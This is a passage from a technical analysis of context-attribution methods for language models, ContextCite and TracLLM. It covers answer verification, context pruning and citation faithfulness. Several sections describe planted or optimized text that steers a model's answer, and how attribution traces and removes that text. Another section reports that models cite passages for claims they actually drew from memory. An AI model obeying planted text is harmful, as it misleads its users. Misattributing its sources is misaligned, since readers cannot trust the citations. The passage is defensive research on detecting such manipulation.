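4. The model sees only the top k sources and says whether the statement follows from them. The probability it gives to "yes" is the verification score.

They used AUROC (AUC for short) to measure how well these scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The table shows the change in AUC compared with using the whole context in step 4, and the change in answer quality (F1) from the pruning experiment described below.

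| Sources kept | HotpotQA: AUC | HotpotQA: F1 | Natural Questions: AUC | Natural Questions: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5.0% | −1.3% | – | – |
| 2 | +3.3% | +2.7% | – | – |
| 4 | +1.4% | +3.1% | +2.5% | −0.4% |
| 8 | +1.5% | +1.3% | +4.8% | +0.6% |
| 16 | +1.2% | 0.0% | +3.3% | +1.2% |
| 32 | – | – | +1.4% | +1.3% |
| 64 | – | – | +1.2% | +0.6% |
| 128 | – | – | −0.4% | −0.1% |

Checking an answer against a few sources works better than checking it against all of them, but the check is still weak. The AUC stays below about 0.68 on HotpotQA and 0.75 on Natural Questions, so an incorrect answer scores higher than a correct one in at least a quarter of pairs.

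The experiment also doesn't show that attribution caused the gain. Its only baseline is the full context, and any shorter text might be easier to check. A better control would pick the same number of sentences by their similarity to the statement. The best result, on HotpotQA with k = 1, is a reason to want that control. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave the model the whole document around each top sentence, so k = 1 means one document. Most HotpotQA questions need facts from two documents, so the statement often shouldn't follow from the text the model was given.

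For this use, the worst error is ranking a needed source below the cutoff. If the check kept only sentence 3 of the library text, "spring 2022" would no longer follow from what was kept, and a correct answer would fail. The order within the top k and the sizes of the scores don't matter. Missing a second copy of a fact is harmless as long as one copy is kept.

The check can also fail when the scores are right. If the model answered from memory, no source has much effect, so the top k sources are largely arbitrary and a true answer may look unsupported. If the model correctly read a false source, its false answer passes the check.

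### Pruning the context and answering again

Pruning uses the same top sources, but the model answers the original question again with only those sources as context. The F1 score measures how much an answer's words overlap with the reference answer's, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

The improvement from pruning appears only for a middle range of k, although Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe it as consistent. Keeping too few sentences removes needed facts, while keeping many changes little, since a limit of 128 sentences leaves many Natural Questions articles whole. The gains on Natural Questions are also small enough that they could be partly luck. If pruning moved the F1 of one question in five by 0.5 in either direction, the average over 1,000 questions would have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. Choosing the best k after seeing the results also makes the gain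 look larger.

Pruning can help even when the model's first answer is wrong, although ContextCite selects the sources behind that answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain this by separating two kinds of error. If the model relied on the wrong sources, pruning keeps those sources and the mistake. If it used the right sources but misinterpreted them because of irrelevant text, removing that text can help.

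This explanation works only if the distraction comes from many sentences that each have a small effect. A single sentence that caused the misreading would make the wrong answer more probable, so it would get a high score and stay in the context. In the earlier case where the model answered spring 2020, the top sources would be sentences 1 and 4 of the library text. Pruning to those two would remove sentence 3, which the model needs to find the right date. Sentence 3 might have a negative weight, so keeping sources with large negative weights might also help.

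Ranking sources in the wrong order at the cutoff is again the most harmful error. It is worse here than in checking, because losing a needed source can turn a right answer into a wrong one instead of just raising a false alarm. Losing every copy of a repeated fact has the same effect, and LASSO can cause that loss when there are many copies. Pruning by influence also requires a first answer and 256 ablations before the model writes the second answer, which is a lot of computation for a gain of at most about 3%.

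### How often ContextCite finds planted text

If planted text changed the answer, it should have a high contributive score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues flag the top-scoring sentences for a person to inspect. Their detection rates are:

| Model and kind of planted text | Cases | Ranked first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, written by hand | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini, optimized by computer | 22 | 85% | 85% |
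| Llama-3-8B, optimized by computer | 91 | 98.8% | 100% |

The paper also claims that ContextCite ranks the planted text first more than 95% of the time for both kinds of text. Only the Llama setting supports that figure. Pooling all the cases gives about 95%, but 91 of the 133 cases come from that setting. The published version of the paper has the same claim and the same table. The two Phi samples are small. In one, 18 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from 70% to 97%. The 85% given for the other can't be exactly right, since 19 of 22 is 86% and 18 of 22 is 82%.

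Some of the misses aren't attribution errors. In one case, Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about a New York town, and ContextCite gave the top score to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire rather than to the planted text. The model refused even without the planted text, so the score was probably right.

These rates apply to contexts that contain planted text. Every context has a top-scoring sentence, so a rule that flags it would also flag a sentence in a harmless article. The experiments don't give a false-alarm rate, and the method is most useful when someone is already suspicious of the answer.

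### Searching by groups

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, looked for several planted texts at once in longer contexts. Their method scores groups of passages first and then narrows the search. To find the top five of 200 passages, it works as follows:

1. Halve the context repeatedly until there are more than five groups, which gives eight groups of 25 passages.
2. Score each group as if it were a single source, and keep the best five.
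3. Split each of those in half and score the ten new groups.
4. Keep the best five and continue until they are single passages.

This takes six rounds and scores at most 58 groups. Estimating Shapley values from 20 random orders would take about 1,160 model runs, compared with 4,000 for scoring all 200 passages directly.

Narrowing the search is risky because a group discarded early is never reconsidered. Wang and colleagues prove that a search using exact Shapley values won't discard relevant sources if the answer depends entirely on one set of at most five sources that are either redundant or jointly necessary. At most five of the groups being scored then contain a member of that set. Those groups share all the credit equally and the rest get none, so the search keeps every member. The proof doesn't cover mixtures, such as one passage that is enough alone and two others that are enough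 together, or the errors from using only 20 orders.

For the Shapley estimate, they also average only the largest 20% of a source's effects, which is four of the 20 orders, rather than all of them. This keeps copies from scoring too low. If five passages are redundant, each has an effect only when it comes first of the five, so its Shapley value is a fifth of the joint effect. The average of its four largest effects is typically about 83% of the joint effect. These scores are useful for ranking, but they no longer add up to the total change.

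Finally, they run the search with three scoring methods: this modified Shapley value, leave-one-out, and the probability of the answer when the model sees a group or passage alone. They then take each passage's highest score.

### Long contexts or repeated text?

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3.1-8B, planting five texts per question. They used 500 ablations for ContextCite so that it would take about as long as TracLLM. The table shows precision, the share of each method's top five passages that contained planted text:

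| Dataset | Passages | Leave-one-out | Each passage alone | ContextCite | TracLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | about 110 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| NarrativeQA | about 180 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| QMSum | about 110 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Natural Questions | 50 | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| HotpotQA | 50 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| MS MARCO | 50 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

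The gap between ContextCite and TracLLM is 8 to 22 percentage points on the three sets of long documents and 4 to 6 points on the sets of 50 search results. Wang and colleagues conclude that ContextCite is less suited to long contexts. Length may matter, but these results don't isolate its effect, because the long documents and the search results also contain different kinds of planted text. Within the long documents, ContextCite does better on NarrativeQA than on MuSiQue, even though NarrativeQA is the longest of the three sets.

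Repetition clearly explains the poor results of leave-one-out, because deleting one of five planted texts leaves four others. It less clearly explains ContextCite's misses. Five perfectly redundant passages would each have a weight of one-sixteenth of their joint effect. With 500 ablations, that weight would be more than four standard errors above zero, enough to put nearly all of them in the top five. ContextCite may have missed some because the copies were unequal or because ordinary passages had real effects. A fairer test of context length would plant one text in contexts of increasing size and give each method the same number of runs.

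The simplest method in the table, running the model on each passage alone, nearly matches TracLLM and takes about 5 seconds per question on the long documents, compared with 6 to 11 minutes for TracLLM. When there is only one planted text, it finds that text 84% of the time in long documents, compared with 93% for TracLLM. It usually fails when two planted texts work only together. In a test of this with GPT-4o mini, it found 14% of the planted texts in long documents, while TracLLM found 95%. It would be sensible to try single passages first and use the group search if they don't explain the answer.

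### Removing what the search finds

In another test, with three planted texts per question, Wang and colleagues removed the top five passages and asked the questions again. In the long documents, the share of questions that got the planted answer fell from 77–96% to 0–3%. For search results it fell from 39–68% to 7–19%, close to the 5–17% seen with nothing planted. Unlike pruning, this method discards the most influential sources. The measure covers only whether the model gave the planted answer, so a different wrong answer counts as a success.

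For tracing, missing a redundant source is the worst error, because a single remaining copy can still produce the planted answer. The order within the top five hardly matters if someone will inspect or remove all five. To catch missed sources, Wang and colleagues remove the top five, check whether the answer has changed, and search again if it hasn't. With ten planted texts in MuSiQue documents, this took 2.11 searches on average and cut the share of planted answers from 79% to 1%.

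### Cited but unused, used but not supportive

Citation checks are usually corroborative, while influence scores are contributive, and the two can disagree in both directions:

| | Source supports the answer | Source doesn't support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| High score | The answer probably rests on the source | The model may have misread the source, or planted text may have changed the answer |
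| Score near zero | The model may have known the answer, or another source may say the same | The source is probably irrelevant |

Models often cite sources that support an answer they didn't get from those sources. Abbas and colleagues changed values in the retrieved passages to find which claims came from the model's memory. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of those claims still had a citation, about the same share as for claims that came from the passages. A citation therefore gave readers almost no information about whether a claim came from the passages or from memory.

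The share of claims that seem to come from memory depends on the replacement. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the replacement shifted a date by two to five years, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. The test partly measures whether a model rejects an implausible date, which is often sensible, so the smallest change gives the best estimate of ordinary behaviour.

Automatic support checkers couldn't tell the two kinds of claim apart. Abbas and colleagues tried four models trained to judge whether one text implies another, with an average AUROC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. They argue that this failure is structural, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote. That argument is sound for unedited passages, where the source does support the claim, but it doesn't explain their result, because the edited passages contradicted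 the claims from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory had its value in the cited passage, so a good checker should have caught them. The experiment mainly shows that these checkers miss changed numbers.

ContextCite did no better, with an AUROC of 0.507 (confidence interval 0.41 to 0.61) using 64 ablations per claim on Qwen2.5-7B. The test covered only one model and few claims from memory, but the result is consistent with the weak performance of leave-one-out on the same task. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the context at the exact position of the disputed value worked better. This method had an average AUROC of 0.79 and needs only two forward passes, but the test supplied the position. When the method had to search every number in the answer, its AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

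Even this signal mostly measures what the model can produce from memory. Of 220 claims that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without any context, 191 still followed the edited passage. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the signal isn't accurate enough to act on. At best, 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory, so if a false alarm is as bad as a miss, flagging claims is worse than not flagging them.

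Calling a citation unused means deciding that one source's effect is close to zero, so the size of a score matters more here than in checking, pruning and tracing, which compare sources with one another. A redundant passage can also score near zero, so one should remove or edit every copy of the fact before calling a citation unused.
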